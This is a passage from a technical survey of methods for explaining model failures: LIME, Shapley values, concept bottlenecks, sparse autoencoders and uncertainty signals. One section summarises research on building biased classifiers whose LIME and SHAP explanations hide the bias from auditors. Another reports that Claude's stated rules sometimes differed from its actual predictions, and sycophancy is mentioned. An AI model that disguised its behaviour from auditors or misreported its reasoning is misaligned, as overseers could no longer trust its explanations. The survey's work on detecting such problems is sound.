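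Still, LIME can reveal a weakness that doesn't show in a test score. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that distinguished messages about Christianity from messages about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out messages. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. The held-out messages came from the same collection and had the same pattern, so relying on headers improved the classifier's score. This explanation suggests "has no header" as a candidate descriptor of failure, which someone could test by removing the headers from some messages and measuring the error rate.

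LIME can explain a prediction only in terms of the chosen parts of the input. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photos "retro". No single patch is responsible for the tone, so a list of patches can't explain the label. Ribeiro and colleagues also accept that a linear fit may be unfaithful where the model is strongly nonlinear even close to the input, but they note that the fit's error on the perturbed copies gives some warning.

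### Dividing a failure rate between two conditions

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. The method adds the members one at a time, records how much each addition changes the total, and averages over every possible order. In machine learning, the members are usually features and the total is the model's output, but the total can also be a failure rate.

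Suppose condition A is "the question is long" and condition B is "the question mixes miles and kilometres". A model fails on 10% of questions with neither condition, 16% with only A, 12% with only B and 30% with both. The task is to divide the increase of 20 percentage points, from 10% to 30%, between A and B.

- If A comes first, it adds 0.16 − 0.10 = 0.06. If it comes second, it adds 0.30 − 0.12 = 0.18. The average is 0.12.
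- If B comes first, it adds 0.12 − 0.10 = 0.02. If it comes second, it adds 0.30 − 0.16 = 0.14. The average is 0.08.

The shares add up to 0.20, but they conceal most of what happened. On their own, the conditions add only 0.06 and 0.02, or 0.08 in total. The other 0.12 is an interaction, which appears only when a question has both conditions, and the Shapley method gives half of it to each. Models with very different failures can therefore get identical shares:

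| Model | Neither | Only A | Only B | Both | Share of A | Share of B | Fall in failures if B is removed from questions with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| No interaction | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| B helps on its own | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.20 |

The share of B equals the benefit of converting all distances to kilometres only in the model with no interaction. In the last model, mixed units make short questions slightly less likely to fail, yet B gets the same positive share. It is better to publish the four failure rates when there are only two conditions, but twenty conditions have too many combinations to list, so some kind of summary is unavoidable.

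### From failure rates to loss

Shapley values can also divide a model's loss, the numerical measure of how wrong an output is, among its features. *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) introduced SAGE, which hides features from the model, measures how much its average loss rises, and divides the increase among the features. SHAP, a widely used Shapley method for single predictions, can be applied to the loss on each input, and averaging the results gives the SAGE values. An exact calculation needs every subset of features, so programs such as the R package described in *xplainfi* (2026) instead sample some of the orders in which features can be revealed to the model.

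SAGE measures how much each feature helps the model predict well, whereas someone investigating a failure usually wants to know why the model did worse on one input than it normally does. *On Shapley Credit Allocation for Interpretability* (2020) separates these two questions. Suppose the loss is 10 when the model always gives its average output, 2 on a typical input, and 9 on the input under investigation. Applied to that input, SAGE would divide the reduction from 10 to 9 among the features. The alternative is to divide the excess of 7 over the typical loss, and to let the true answer receive a share too, because an unusual true answer may be the reason for the error.

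Hiding a feature may change the correct answer, which complicates attributing a model's loss to input features but not attributing its output. If someone greys out the dog in a photo, "dog" is no longer the correct label, so a loss computed against that label doesn't measure a mistake. This is less of a problem for features such as lighting or question length, which can often change without affecting the answer.

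*A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) points out that Shapley values can give credit to a feature the model never uses if it correlates with one the model does use. The paper proposes a modified version of SAGE that avoids this under certain assumptions about the data and the loss. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey, warns against choosing features by their Shapley scores, citing counterexamples by Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen in which the Shapley axioms do not lead to a good subset.

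*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a more general limit. When features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete. Suppose two features carry almost the same information. One training run may produce a model that relies on the first, and another run an equally accurate model that relies on the second. A ranking that is faithful to each model will change between runs, so any fixed ranking will be wrong about one of them. The solution is to leave the two features unranked relative to each other, which may lose little when the features are descriptors. For example, "long" and "has many steps" could share one place in a list until someone finds long questions with few steps.

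### Tracing errors to chemistry or structure

Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024), in *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, used Shapley values to study a model's errors directly. They trained models to predict formation energy, using data that left out every material containing a particular element, then tested them on those materials. Most of these tests were easy. On a database of 146,000 materials, the neural network ALIGNN scored an R² above 0.95 for 85% of the elements, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. The exceptions were mainly nonmetals such as hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen. ALIGNN systematically overestimated the energies of hydrogen and oxygen compounds.

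Li and colleagues first looked for a property that would explain which elements were hard, but found none. Training set size correlated only weakly with performance (−0.2). The hard elements tend to attract electrons strongly or lie at the edge of the periodic table. But ALIGNN scored above 0.96 on sulphur, chlorine and bromine, which also attract electrons strongly, and on caesium and bismuth, which lie near a corner.

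They then asked whether the errors came from the chemistry of the left-out element or from unfamiliar crystal structures:

1. They trained a model made of decision trees without the element, and used it to predict the energy of every material in the database.
2. They trained a second model of the same kind to predict the first model's errors, using 145 features of the chemical formula and 128 features of the structure.
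3. For each material that contained the left-out element, they used SHAP to divide the second model's output among the features, and added up the shares for chemistry and for structure.

For hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen, the chemistry shares were much larger than the structure shares. They were also mostly negative, as expected when correcting energies that are too high. Li and colleagues conclude that the poor results are mainly due to chemistry, because the relation between chemistry and energy differs too much between these materials and the others.

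Fitting a second model to the errors avoids the main weakness of ordinary surrogates, but this test may favour chemistry. The first model was trained on all the materials without the left-out element, so most of its large errors should be on materials that contain it. The second model can correct a good part of those errors by recognising which materials contain the element, hydrogen for example, and this is much easier from a chemical formula than from a structure. The test would then attribute much of the error to chemistry even if unusual structures caused it. The second model was also trained on the same materials whose errors it was meant to explain, so nobody knows how well its corrections would work on held-out materials. Training it on hydrogen compounds alone, and testing it on hydrogen compounds left out of the training, would address both problems.

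Other results in the study support the conclusion better. When Li and colleagues left out whole symmetry groups instead of elements, ALIGNN scored above 0.95 in every test, so an unfamiliar symmetry rarely caused large errors. This evidence isn't decisive because, as they point out, crystals with different symmetries can have nearly the same structure.

They also found a descriptor that worked across many tests, the number of training materials close to a given material in the model's internal representation. In one database, 87% of the oxygen compounds lay outside the region that the training data covered. R² was close to 0 for these compounds but above 0.9 for the rest. Users can use this descriptor to identify unreliable predictions, but a position in the internal representation has no obvious meaning to a chemist.

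### When explanations disagree

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 almost always used several feature attribution methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The interviewees cared whether the methods named the same top features, in the same order and with the same sign.

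Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures and compared LIME, a version of SHAP and four methods based on gradients, which are the rates at which the output changes with each feature. The results depended on the type of data:

- On COMPAS data, with seven features and a neural network, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders (a negative correlation) for several defendants.
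- On news articles, most pairs put fewer than 10% of the top 11 words in the same position.
- On photos, LIME and SHAP agreed well when the features were large patches, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Two gradient methods that worked on single pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

Some of the measures are easier to satisfy than others. For COMPAS, the researchers compared the top five of seven features. Two random sets of five share 71% of their members on average and always at least 60%, so a high score for naming the same features means little there.

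Two attribution methods can disagree without either being wrong, because they can measure different things. Suppose a model's output is three times the value of one feature, and that feature is 0 in both the input being explained and the baseline (the reference input used for comparison). The gradient is 3, because the output changes by three times any change in the feature. The feature's contribution relative to the baseline is 0, because its value is the same in both inputs. Both numbers are correct, and the choice between them depends on whether the reader wants to know how sensitive the output is to the feature or how much the feature moved the output from its baseline value.

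In practice, people often don't choose that way. When Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations, in 86% of answers they relied on an arbitrary preference, such as a favourite method, or said they didn't know how to decide. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trains models so that the methods agree more, though two methods that agree can both be wrong about the failures. The paper treats explanations as one signal among several in debugging.

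### Manipulated explanations

People can also deliberately build models whose explanations mislead. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built classifiers that used only race or gender to make decisions on real data about defendants, communities and borrowers, but whose explanations made them look unbiased. LIME ranked an irrelevant feature as the most important for every held-out case in two of the datasets and for 91% in the third. SHAP was harder to fool, ranking an irrelevant feature first for 84% to 100% of cases in the simplest version of the test and for about 70% in a harder one. The classifiers built to fool SHAP also reproduced only 75% to 91% of the original biased decisions, while those built to fool LIME reproduced all of them.

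This finding matters most to outside auditors, since developers who study their own model have little reason to deceive themselves. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence. An auditor can also avoid the problem by measuring error rates on real cases from each group, because the only way to hide a difference in error rates on those cases is to eliminate it.

### Attributions that do no better than guessing

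Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that even correctly computed attributions can be uninformative. Their theorem covers methods with two properties that many people consider desirable. First, the features' shares must add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on a baseline. Second, if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's share must depend only on its own function. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a baseline input to the actual one.

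A feature's attribution can be positive even when raising the feature slightly would lower the model's output. Suppose two models each have a single feature, x. Near the input x = 0, one model outputs x and the other outputs −x. Both have an average output of −1 on the baseline because of how they behave far from 0. At x = 0 both models output 0, so the feature's attribution is 0 − (−1) = 1 in each, but raising x slightly increases the first model's output and decreases the second's.

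Bilodeau and colleagues show that flexible models such as neural networks always leave room for such pairs. They describe a test by its sensitivity, the share of real effects it detects, and its specificity, the share of absent effects it correctly rules out. In the worst case, any test based only on these attributions satisfies

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

and a coin toss also reaches 1. This is a statement about the worst possible models, and real networks might be better behaved. So the researchers trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and asked two questions about individual features: whether raising the feature would raise the output, and whether changing it would affect the output much at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, an averaged version of them called SmoothGrad, and LIME sometimes did much better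 on tables of data, but on images every method was close to guessing.

Attributions may still be useful for some purposes despite these results. All the methods give correct answers to such questions when the model is linear, and the theorem concerns how the output changes near one input, not which features matter across a whole dataset. But an engineer who wants to prevent a failure needs to know how the output changes near a particular input, which is the kind of question the theorem covers.

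Bilodeau and colleagues recommend asking the model directly, by changing the feature and looking at the output. If the output can't change faster than the feature does, the chance of detecting an effect of at least ε somewhere in a range of width δ on either side, using n random values, is at least

1 − (1 − 2ε/δ)ⁿ

For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this probability is 1 − 0.6ⁿ, so five queries give a 92% chance. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together, and reaches about 20,000 for ten features. Testing a few descriptors directly therefore takes few queries, but finding them in a long list takes many, and an attribution might still help to choose candidates from the list. To explain failures, the investigator also needs to know the correct answer to each altered input.

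### Interpretable models from the start

Rudin would avoid most of these problems by using a model that people can read, at least for high-stakes decisions. The model is then its own explanation, so the explanation can't be unfaithful. Rudin argues that, contrary to common belief, such models aren't necessarily less accurate on structured data with meaningful features. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms she compared differed by at most 1%. Because the team could read the results, they found and corrected faults in the data, which improved the predictions more than changing the algorithm did.

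She also reports that three rules using only age and the number of past crimes predict rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 inputs. If people enter each input wrongly 1% of the time, about 73% of COMPAS forms will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). Anyone who uses a second model to explain a black box has to check both models for faults.

Ribeiro and colleagues argue for treating models as black boxes when explaining them, because many of the most accurate classifiers are not interpretable. The same method can then be used to compare all models, including future ones. The explanation can also use simpler terms than the model does, such as words in place of embeddings. In experiments with their method, LIME, non-experts used the explanations to pick the classifier that would work better on new data.

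The two sides are partly discussing different problems. Few people would use a neural network to score defendants if three rules based on a handful of facts did as well. Nobody has such a short set of rules for translating a document or writing a program, so the choice there is whether to explain a black box or leave it unexplained. Rudin accepts that deep learning has large advantages in computer vision, and suggests building some interpretability into the network. Concept bottleneck models, for example, first predict named concepts and then use them to predict the answer.

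An interpretable model would still need a failure model. Goldschmidt's rule, for example, is easy to read, but reading it does not reveal that it fails on most iodides. Rudin's argument does support keeping the failure model short enough to read. She prefers the terms "summaries of predictions" or "trends" for most explanations of black boxes, and either would suit a list of descriptors until someone has tested whether the descriptors cause the failures.

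### A language model's stated rule

A language model's description of the rule it used can serve as a surrogate. Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026), in *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, compared such descriptions with the model's actual predictions. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 a table of labelled examples as text and asked it to label new rows in one pass, without tools. The results apply only to unaided prediction, because a model that could run code might fit a standard classifier instead.

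The researchers first tested five possible descriptors of the failures, changing one thing at a time. Making the classes easier to separate helped Claude much less than it helped standard methods. Rounding the numbers or asking for fewer labels at once made no difference. The text format wasn't the problem either, since Claude could find and copy a column that contained the answer in tables with up to 60 columns. The number of columns did matter. When the researchers mixed the original columns at random to make wider or narrower tables, Claude was the only one of nine methods that got worse as the tables widened. The same thing happened when they spread two columns of artificial data over as many as 64, which added no information and left the task essentially the same.

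Next they looked for a surrogate among 252 versions of standard classifiers. On 20 tasks with only two columns, the best one agreed with Claude on 91.6% of points. A much simpler rule, which gives each point the label of the nearest labelled example, agreed on 91.0%. On the real tables, which had more columns, no classifier agreed with Claude on more than 64.8% of predictions, and replacing some of the classifier's answers with the most common label raised agreement by at most 0.64 percentage points. Even with two columns, the disagreements were mostly near the boundaries between classes, where errors are also likely. The nearest-example rule may therefore describe Claude's successes much better than its failures.

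Finally, they asked Claude to state its rule for each of the 20 two-column tasks, and drew the boundary that the rule implied:

| Predictions matched the data | Stated rule matched the data | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 6 |
| Yes | No | 4 |
| No | No | 10 |

In four tasks, Claude labelled the points mostly correctly but gave a plausible rule that would have labelled them differently. Someone who trusted the rule would have expected failures that did not happen. Garnelo and Czarnecki advise treating such statements as diagnostic clues rather than direct evidence of the computation. They judged the matches by eye, and they have a stake in the subject because they also wrote the white paper for Nexus, a model designed for tables.

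The ten tasks in the last row matter most for explaining failures. Both the predictions and the stated rule were wrong about the data on these tasks, but the comparison doesn't show whether they were wrong in the same way. If they were, the rule would be a good surrogate. To find out, someone could label all 400 points of each task by the stated rule and count how many of Claude's errors it reproduces, then do the same for the nearest-example rule.

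## Descriptors taken from inside the network

A description of the input can predict a model's failures without identifying anything the model computed. "In snow" might predict a photo classifier's errors because the classifier relies on green backgrounds, because it misjudges the colour of fur, or because animals look smaller in winter photos. Each cause needs a different fix. Asking a language model for its rule doesn't reliably reveal the cause either, since Claude's stated rules sometimes differed from its predictions. Some researchers therefore look for descriptors in a network's internal activity, the numbers it computes between the input and the output.

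### Features from a different network

Singla and colleagues used internal features early on, but they took them from a separate robust network (one trained to resist adversarial examples), not from the standard classifier whose errors they wanted to explain.

The Barlow method works on one class at a time. It picks the 20 features that carry the most information about whether the classifier erred, then fits a decision tree with at most three levels to predict the errors. In one case, 20.9% of the photos that the classifier labelled "Rhodesian Ridgeback", a breed of dog, showed something else. The error rate was 31.8% among photos where a feature that seems to respond to dog collars was weak. These photos account for 46% of the wrong labels, which implies an error rate of about 16% where the feature was strong. The description "no collar" is easy to understand, but someone would have to edit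 collars out of photos to learn whether the classifier relies on them.

Singla and colleagues also used the robust network's features to explain that network's own errors. They looked for groups of photos that had an error rate more than 10 points above the class average and contained more than a fifth of the class's errors. Decision trees with a single split found such a group for 98% of classes in the robust network, compared with 60% in the standard one. A network's own features may therefore explain its errors better than another network's features do. But robust networks tend to make more errors on ordinary photos, which makes a 10-point gap easier to reach. The analysis used training photos because there were too few others per class. As a result, many of the groups may not have unusually high error rates on new photos.

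People could understand most of the features. Crowd workers rated 1,200 of them on how easy they were to understand and on how confident the workers were in their own descriptions, and more than 800 averaged above 3 on both. Fourteen machine learning practitioners each examined two groups of photos, and four of them could not describe the features in one of their groups. One difficulty was that a single feature could combine unrelated things, such as sky and wires.

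### Models built from named concepts

A concept bottleneck model makes its decisions from features that people have named beforehand. Its concept encoder takes a photo and gives each concept on a fixed list a probability, such as 0.9 for "medium size". A label predictor then chooses the class from these probabilities alone. Investigators can overwrite a probability, which is called an intervention, and see how the answer changes.

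Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, use interventions to group and name such a model's errors:

1. For each misclassified photo, the program sets one concept to "absent" and then to "present", and measures how far the class probabilities move each time. It scores the concept by a weighted average of the two movements, and keeps the concepts with the highest scores for each class.
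2. It clusters the errors by these concepts only. The clustering favours groups whose members share both the true values of the concepts and the values that the model predicted.
3. To name a cluster, it changes the concepts again and measures how much each change affects a photo's probability of belonging to the cluster. The concepts with the largest effects become the keywords.

The score in the first step is

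T = (1 − c) × KL(ŷ₀ ‖ ŷ) + c × KL(ŷ₁ ‖ ŷ)

Here c is the encoder's probability that the concept is present, and ŷ is the original class probabilities. ŷ₀ and ŷ₁ are the class probabilities after setting the concept to absent and to present, respectively. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ.

Konforti and colleagues tested CB-SLICE on four datasets, each with two groups of inputs on which a model was expected to fail. They measured precision-at-10, as in the tests of Domino, and the share of the whole discovered slice that belonged to the known group. For bottleneck models whose two parts were trained together, the results were:

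| Dataset | Known weak groups | Precision-at-10, Domino | Precision-at-10, CB-SLICE | Share of slice, Domino | Share of slice, CB-SLICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Land birds on water; water birds on land | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| CelebA | Blond men; women with heavy makeup | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| MetaShift | Cats outdoors; dogs indoors | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.86 |
| MNIST-Sum (adding two digits) | Two 1s that aren't red; two 2s | 0.41 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.95 |

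The scores don't reflect CB-SLICE's advantage in using the true concept labels of the misclassified photos. These labels included the properties that define most of the groups, such as the background of a bird photo or the colour of a digit. A plain table of error rates for each concept, made with the same labels, might have been enough to find many of the groups. Konforti and colleagues suggest that CB-SLICE did better because it clusters only errors. Neither measure shows how much of a known group a method found, so a small, pure slice can score well.

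#### Whether the explanations are more faithful

Domino and PRIME take their descriptions from models that play no part in the failing classifier's decision. Konforti and colleagues argue that CB-SLICE is more faithful because its keywords are quantities the classifier uses to compute its answer.

CB-SLICE's best example is a slice of land birds that the model misclassified as water birds. The keywords show that the model had also wrongly predicted "medium size" for these birds. About 94% of the medium-sized birds in the dataset are water birds, so this mistake, together with a lake in the background, is strong evidence for the wrong class. The background alone doesn't explain the errors, because the model classified about 80% of land birds on water correctly.

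In other slices, the model predicted every keyword correctly but still got the class wrong. The fault is then in the label predictor, often because a combination of concepts was rare in training. This distinction is the best argument for looking inside the network, because encoder and label predictor faults need different repairs, and a description of the input alone could be the same for both. An encoder that gets size wrong needs better training on size, while a label predictor that was trained on few photos of blond men needs more of them.

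However, the only evidence for faithfulness is examples like these, and the scores have two weaknesses. First, a concept's score gives little weight to confident mistakes. Suppose that setting either of two concepts to "absent" would lower the probability of "water bird" from 90% to 30%, a divergence of 1.03. If the encoder gave the first concept a probability of 0.60, this change adds (1 − 0.60) × 1.03, or 0.41, to its score. If it gave the second 0.95, the change adds only 0.05, so the second concept is less likely to make the list even though it may be the worse mistake.

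Second, the interventions that produce the keywords measure the effect on cluster membership, not on the classification, so a keyword may describe what the photos in a cluster have in common without being the reason for the errors. Konforti and colleagues could test this with their existing labels by setting the keyword concepts to their true values and counting how many errors disappear. Correcting an equal number of other concepts would give a baseline.

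#### Missing concepts and leakage

CB-SLICE works only on models built with concepts. Someone who trains a bottleneck model to explain an existing black box learns about the bottleneck model's failures, which may differ from the black box's. Konforti and colleagues acknowledge that the list of concepts must also be complete enough to describe the failures. Labelling concepts for every training photo can be expensive.

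Information can also leak past the concepts, because the label predictor receives probabilities rather than yes-or-no answers, and small differences between them can carry information that the names don't mention. For example, when the two parts train together, the encoder might learn to give "medium size" a probability of 0.81 for birds with webbed feet and 0.83 for others. The label predictor could use the difference, but a person would read both numbers as "medium-sized". Setting the concept to 0 or 1 would then remove the hidden information too, and the investigator would wrongly attribute the whole effect to size. Training the encoder first removes the training pressure to encode such differences, though its probabilities may still carry some extra information.

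### Sparse autoencoders

Most networks have no list of named concepts, and a sparse autoencoder is a way to look for one after training. It is a small second network that rewrites the activity of one layer as a longer list of features, almost all of them zero for any given input, and then tries to rebuild the original activity from that list. In the notation of Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, training minimises the average of

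‖h − b − Dz‖² + λΩ(z)

Here h is the layer's activity, z is the list of features, D holds one direction for each feature, and b is a constant. The first term is the error in rebuilding h. The second is a penalty for using many features, and λ sets its strength. *Position* (2025) explains the reason for the penalty, which is that a large dataset may involve many concepts but a single sentence or image involves only a few. If a network stores features in superposition, as Gorton and Lewis propose, a sparse autoencoder might separate them. A language model then usually writes a label for each feature, based on texts that activate it.

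Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, use these features as descriptors of weakness. They average a feature's activation over the tokens of each question, then compute the model's score on that feature:

score = Σ (activation × correctness) / Σ activation

Suppose a feature has activations of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 on three questions, and the model gets only the first one wrong. The feature's score is (0.1 + 0.1)/1.0 = 0.2, although the model answered two of the three correctly. A score near zero over all benchmarks counts as a gap. The method found known weaknesses of open models, such as sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong.

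Many such gaps could arise by chance, because the feature list for one of the models, Llama-3.1-8B, has more than 45,000 entries. If the model fails half of all questions and a feature is active on only three, the model has a one-in-eight chance of failing all three. A thousand such features would produce about 125 false gaps, and the investigator would need held-out questions to identify them.

Bohacek and colleagues' method can also analyse a model using an autoencoder trained on another model. This is convenient, but, as with Barlow, the features then don't come from the failing model itself. *BehaviorBox* (2025) moves further from the model's internal activity by training a sparse autoencoder on word embeddings together with the probabilities that language models assigned to each word, to find kinds of text on which the models differ.

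#### Comparison with simple probes

An investigator could fit a model that predicts failures from a few features together, rather than scoring each feature separately. This model could be compared with a probe, a simple classifier such as logistic regression trained directly on the layer's activity. A probe has thousands of unlabeled weights, so nobody can interpret it. If sparse features represent the relevant information more cleanly, a few of them should predict failures about as well as the probe does.

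So far, sparse autoencoder features have mostly not outperformed ordinary probes. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) compared the two on 113 datasets under four difficult conditions: few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data unlike the training data. Classifiers built on sparse features did worse on average than logistic regression in all four. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) tested whether a model's activations can be used to detect that a question is answerable. Probes did better than sparse features within a dataset, and performance on other datasets varied widely.

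*Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025) reports the opposite, that sparse features beat probes on most tasks. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that such positive results came from comparisons with probes that used only the activity at the last token. Much of the apparent advantage of sparse features disappeared when *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* added probes that could use every token. But the studies also differ in their data and models, so the choice of probe may not explain the whole disagreement.

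*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) includes two useful controls in its comparison: 20 active features picked at random, and the single direction in which the activity varies most. If either control predicted as well as 20 carefully chosen features, the labels of the chosen features would explain little.

#### Different features from the same data

A descriptor also loses much of its value if it disappears when someone repeats the training. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites a paper by Paulo and Belrose reporting that sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features. The features an autoencoder finds also depend on its settings. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an experiment on artificial data made from 128 known features, where one common type of autoencoder recovered 98.4% of them when it could use 20 features per input, but 23.4% when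 it could use 50. The true features of a real language model are unknown, so recovery can't be checked this way.

An investigator could train several autoencoders and keep only the descriptors that recur across them. This would remove descriptors that one training run produced by chance, but Lamsiyah and colleagues warn that recurrence doesn't show that a feature means what its label says.

A feature's absence is even harder to interpret. A specialised feature can replace a general one on some inputs, which researchers call absorption. For instance, a snow feature might stay at zero on photos of ski slopes because a "ski slope" feature already represents the snow there. A rule such as "fails when the snow feature is off" would then include some very snowy photos.

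#### How far to trust the labels

Labels usually come from the inputs that activate a feature most, which Lamsiyah and colleagues consider weak evidence that a label is right. A better test is whether someone can use the label to predict which new texts will activate the feature, including texts that almost fit the label but shouldn't activate it. They also cite work in which features from untrained networks with random weights got overall interpretability scores similar to those from trained ones, so a high score of this kind doesn't show that a feature reflects anything the network learned.

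Bohacek and colleagues found that, across ten benchmarks of facts, mathematics, reasoning and bias, one of the ten most active features had a label about English Premier League football, "especially about Manchester teams". One benchmark may contain a lot of football news, or the feature may respond to something much broader. If the model did badly on inputs that activate this feature, its developers could not tell from the label alone whether to look for more football stories.

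### Task heads and weak signals

Some components of a language model can be interpreted without a written label. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. They converted each head's output into the words it most favours. On the prompt "The capital city of Japan is", some heads produced words such as "cities", which describe the task rather than the answer. They call these heads *lexical task heads*.

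One study examined why a model can succeed or fail at the same task depending on how the prompt is worded. One model's accuracy on antonyms differed by a factor of four between prompts. Across 17 simple tasks, 73% of the task heads that were active when the prompt gave written instructions were also active when it gave examples instead. Prompts that led to correct answers activated more of these heads, and more strongly, than prompts that failed.

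Giving the model more examples usually raised both its accuracy and the heads' activity. In 14 of the 17 tasks, accuracy correlated positively with either the number of active heads or their strength. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because each task had two chances to show a positive correlation. If the two correlations were independent and each had an even chance of being positive, about 13 tasks would show at least one by chance.

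An intervention provides better evidence. Yang and colleagues repaired some failures by taking the heads' average activity on successful prompts, copying it into the failed prompts, and scaling it up. In a related test, they gave the model only the subject, such as "Japan:", with no instruction or example. Activating the heads recovered 10% to 90% of performance, depending on the task, while activity copied from a related task didn't have the same effect. Still, a successful repair doesn't prove that weak heads caused the original failure. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case where an edit changed a model's answer through a route the model had not been using.

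Task heads can also suggest descriptors of the input. Yang and colleagues gave the model "Hwasong-6: North Korea" as an example of a product and its producer. North Korea is also the missile's country. When asked about the Bluesmobile, a car from a film, the model answered "America" instead of "Dodge". Prompts with this example activated the heads for "company" less and those for "country" more. "Contains an example that fits two tasks" is therefore a good candidate descriptor, and a person could check for it before running the model.

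The definition of a task head is loose. A head qualifies if, in at least 10% of prompts, at least one of its ten top words appears on a list for the task. People wrote the original lists, though lists from language models gave comparable results. The method suits tasks that a single word can describe, and many tasks have no such word, although Yang and colleagues had some success with two-step questions and with switching a model from JavaScript to Python. They don't report how well the heads' activity predicts failure on held-out prompts.

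### Uncertainty while the model writes

Another signal is the network's output, the probabilities it assigns to possible next tokens. Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Fail*, used these probabilities to predict which reasoning problems a model would get wrong. They computed five measures of uncertainty, including entropy and the gap in probability between the two most likely tokens. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the gap is 0.8 and the entropy is 0.33. If each has a probability of 0.5, the gap is zero and the entropy is 0.69. They fed the average and the maximum of each measure to a logistic regression.

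They computed these numbers for the first 128 tokens of the reasoning, for longer stretches up to 2,048, and for the full reasoning. If an early stretch predicted failure better than the full reasoning, they called the failures *committed*, because the model seemed to have settled on a wrong path early. If the full reasoning predicted failure best, they called the pattern *persistent uncertainty*. Of 23 combinations of a model and a benchmark (one benchmark was split by difficulty for one model), 14 showed committed failures and nine showed persistent uncertainty.

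Thoria and colleagues report that their predictions held in 20 of the 23 cases, including all 14 committed ones. But they had classed a case as committed because an early stretch did better, so the result for these 14 follows from the definition. The average advantage of the early stretch was also small, at 0.013 in PR-AUC, which averages the share of warnings that are correct as the warnings cover more of the failures. The labels describe whole sets of answers, so a user can't tell from them whether a particular answer is a committed failure.

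On the difficult science questions of GPQA Diamond, asking the model the same question 15 times and measuring how often its answers agreed predicted failures much better than token uncertainty in a single answer. The PR-AUC was about 0.78 for agreement and about 0.42 for uncertainty. Agreement was far better even for the model whose failures were labelled committed, although it should work badly for such failures because the model would repeat the same mistake. Adding token uncertainty to agreement raised the PR-AUC by 0.026 to 0.045, but all three intervals included zero. The main advantage of token uncertainty is that it needs only one answer. It might also help users decide which questions are worth asking 15 times.

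The model also answered each question only once for the uncertainty measurements. A high score could therefore mean that the signal indicates which questions are hard, rather than which runs have gone wrong. Bulut found this with a predictor that used a model's internal state.

### What a person can read

These signals differ in how readable they are and in when they become available:

| Signal | When it is available | What a person can read from it |
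|---|---|---|
| Features of a separate robust network | Before the failing model runs | A visual property, for most features |
| Bottleneck concepts | Before the class prediction | A named concept, if nothing leaks past it |
| Sparse autoencoder features | Once the model has read the question | A written label, which may be wrong |
| Lexical task heads | Once the model has read the prompt | Words for the task the model is attempting |
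| Token uncertainty | While the model writes its answer | That the model is unsure, but not why |
| Probe on internal activity | Once the model has read the question | Only a risk score |

Bottleneck concepts are also limited as warnings, because a user can see that the model predicted "medium size" but can't tell whether that is a mistake without knowing the true size.

A probe can still help an investigator who wants a readable explanation, by showing how much the readable descriptors miss. Suppose five named features predict failure with an AUROC of 0.70 on held-out questions and a probe reaches 0.85. The network's activity then contains a good deal of information about its failures that the five features don't capture, so looking for more descriptors makes sense. If both score 0.70, more descriptors of the same activity are unlikely to help much.

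## Testing whether a descriptor is faithful

A descriptor can describe a model inaccurately whether it comes from a rating scale, a cluster of failures or a network's internal activity. Researchers disagree about what would make a descriptor true of a model, so an investigator has to define "faithful" before choosing a test.

### Three meanings of faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers should test whether an explanation is faithful separately from whether it is plausible. For a descriptor of failures, "faithful" could mean any of these:

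- The descriptor predicts the failures. The model fails more often on inputs that have it, including new ones.
- The descriptor names a cause. Changing it and nothing else changes how often the model fails.
- The descriptor matches the computation. The network represents this property internally and uses it in producing the wrong answers.

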